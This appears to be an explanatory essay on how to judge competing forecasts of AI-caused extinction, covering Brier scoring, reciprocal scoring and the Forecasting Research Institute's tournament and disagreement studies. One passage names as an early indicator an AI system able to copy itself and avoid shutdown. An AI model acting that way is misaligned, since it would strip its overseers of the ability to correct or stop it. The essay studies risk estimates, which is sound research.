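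### Why survival won't settle it

If humanity survives to 2100, the experts' 3 per cent forecast of extinction will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent forecast will get 0.00001, both nearly perfect. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would then be 50.7 per cent sure of the superforecasters. To favour them by 20 to 1, she would need to see about 110 unrelated risks with the same pair of forecasts pass without a disaster.

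Extinction would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody could use that evidence or pay the winners. This creates a problem for the scoring rule too. A forecaster who believes the chance is q and states p gets a penalty of p² only if humanity survives, so she expects a penalty of

(1 − q) × p²

This penalty is lowest when a forecaster sets p to zero, whatever she believes, so a rule that normally rewards honesty instead rewards her for denying the risk. The tournament's organisers therefore mostly rewarded other things, including forecasts of nearer events.

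Near-term events provide little evidence about which group's extinction forecast is better if the two groups agree about those events. According to the organisers' report, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, there was "little or no separation" between the groups' forecasts of three benchmark scores for 2030. When the organisers told superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction rose from 0.38 to 1 per cent, still only a third of the experts' figure. Proof that AI was progressing quickly would therefore remove only part of the disagreement.

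### Substitutes for the outcome

To get around the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute used the tournament's 38 resolved questions to test whether people with better short-run scores gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This may mean that skill at two-year forecasts doesn't carry over to forecasts about 2100, but the test is weak. Some of the questions were about hydrogen prices and carbon capture, and luck has a large effect on scores over 38 questions. If luck explained three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15, roughly the smallest that a sample of 169 people could reliably detect.

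The results are similar for the laboratory trial. The median estimated chance of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 per cent among the 15 people who best forecast the trial's result, compared with 0.3 per cent among all respondents. That difference is small, given that the middle half of all answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent. It may also reflect the group's makeup more than its accuracy, since ten of the 15 were superforecasters.

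Organisers can also use reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict other people's answers. Separate teams of skilled forecasters predict each other's median forecast, so the organisers can score them within days even if the event is decades away. Karger and colleagues proposed this for existential risks in 2022 and write that on short-run questions the results correlate highly with ordinary accuracy. In the tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

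That is slight evidence for the lower estimates, but it could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. If most participants give low estimates, someone who shares their opinion will predict them well without knowing any more about AI. The method can also reward conformity, since a forecaster who believes the risk is 5 per cent but expects the other team to say 1 per cent does best by saying 1 per cent. Karger and colleagues propose rules to make honest guesses the best strategy, but still advise treating the scores as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes.

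In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The believers' own forecasts were extreme only for the long run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when events are less likely to embarrass them. A simpler possibility is that the believers expected trouble only once AI became far more powerful, so ordinary short-run forecasts would be consistent with their views.

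For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute also looked for early events that would change people's minds. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023 to discuss the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. By the end, the worried group's median estimate was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

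One of the best early indicators they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 per cent.

An example from the study helps explain why the gap would shrink so little. A sceptic whose initial estimate is 1 per cent thinks an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. She would raise her estimate to 3.4 per cent if it happened and lower it to 0.4 per cent if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average to her initial 1 per cent, as consistent estimates must. The event would more than triple her estimate but still leave it far below an opponent's 25 per cent.

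The two sides agreed about much of the future. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in nearly every part of the economy. They gave similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent, to a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group expected this in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

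Much of the disagreement came from what each side compared AI with, and benchmark scores for 2030 cannot settle which comparison is right. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps.

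### Domain experts or superforecasters

The strongest reason to trust the domain experts is that they assigned a higher probability than the superforecasters did to the AI progress that followed the tournament. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-run questions, and their usual method of starting from a base rate gives little guidance when the possible base rates range from 0.04 per cent to 95 per cent.

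Some superforecasters may also have dismissed AI because they suspected recent progress was just another round of hype, which now looks mistaken. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most, recalls that many of the others had this suspicion. But when the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, most didn't want to change their forecasts, so suspicion of hype can't have been the whole explanation.

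McCluskey also gives a reason to doubt the experts. He noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. People who think AI might kill everyone are also more likely to choose AI risk as a career, so a high average estimate among specialists partly reflects who enters the field. The experts were also pessimistic about more than AI. They put the chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100 at 20 per cent, compared with the superforecasters' 9 per cent. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their estimates reflect a general outlook more than knowledge of AI.

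Superforecasters have shown that they can set aside general dispositions of this kind, at least on short-run questions, and they have less professional stake in the answer. However, a commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that several forecasters who had repeatedly done well in another contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The group is small and hand-picked, but its estimates weaken the argument that skilled forecasters in general think the risk is tiny.

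The short-run evidence leans towards the experts on how fast AI improves, and very slightly towards the superforecasters on how much people can do with it. The chance of extinction depends on both, and on how an AI far more capable than today's would behave, which no resolved question has tested. There is therefore too little evidence to justify choosing the experts' 3 per cent over the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, or the reverse.

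The choice of forecast may not matter much for some decisions. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought that a 1 per cent chance and a 25 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity were both "too damn high", so governments should respond to them in the same way.
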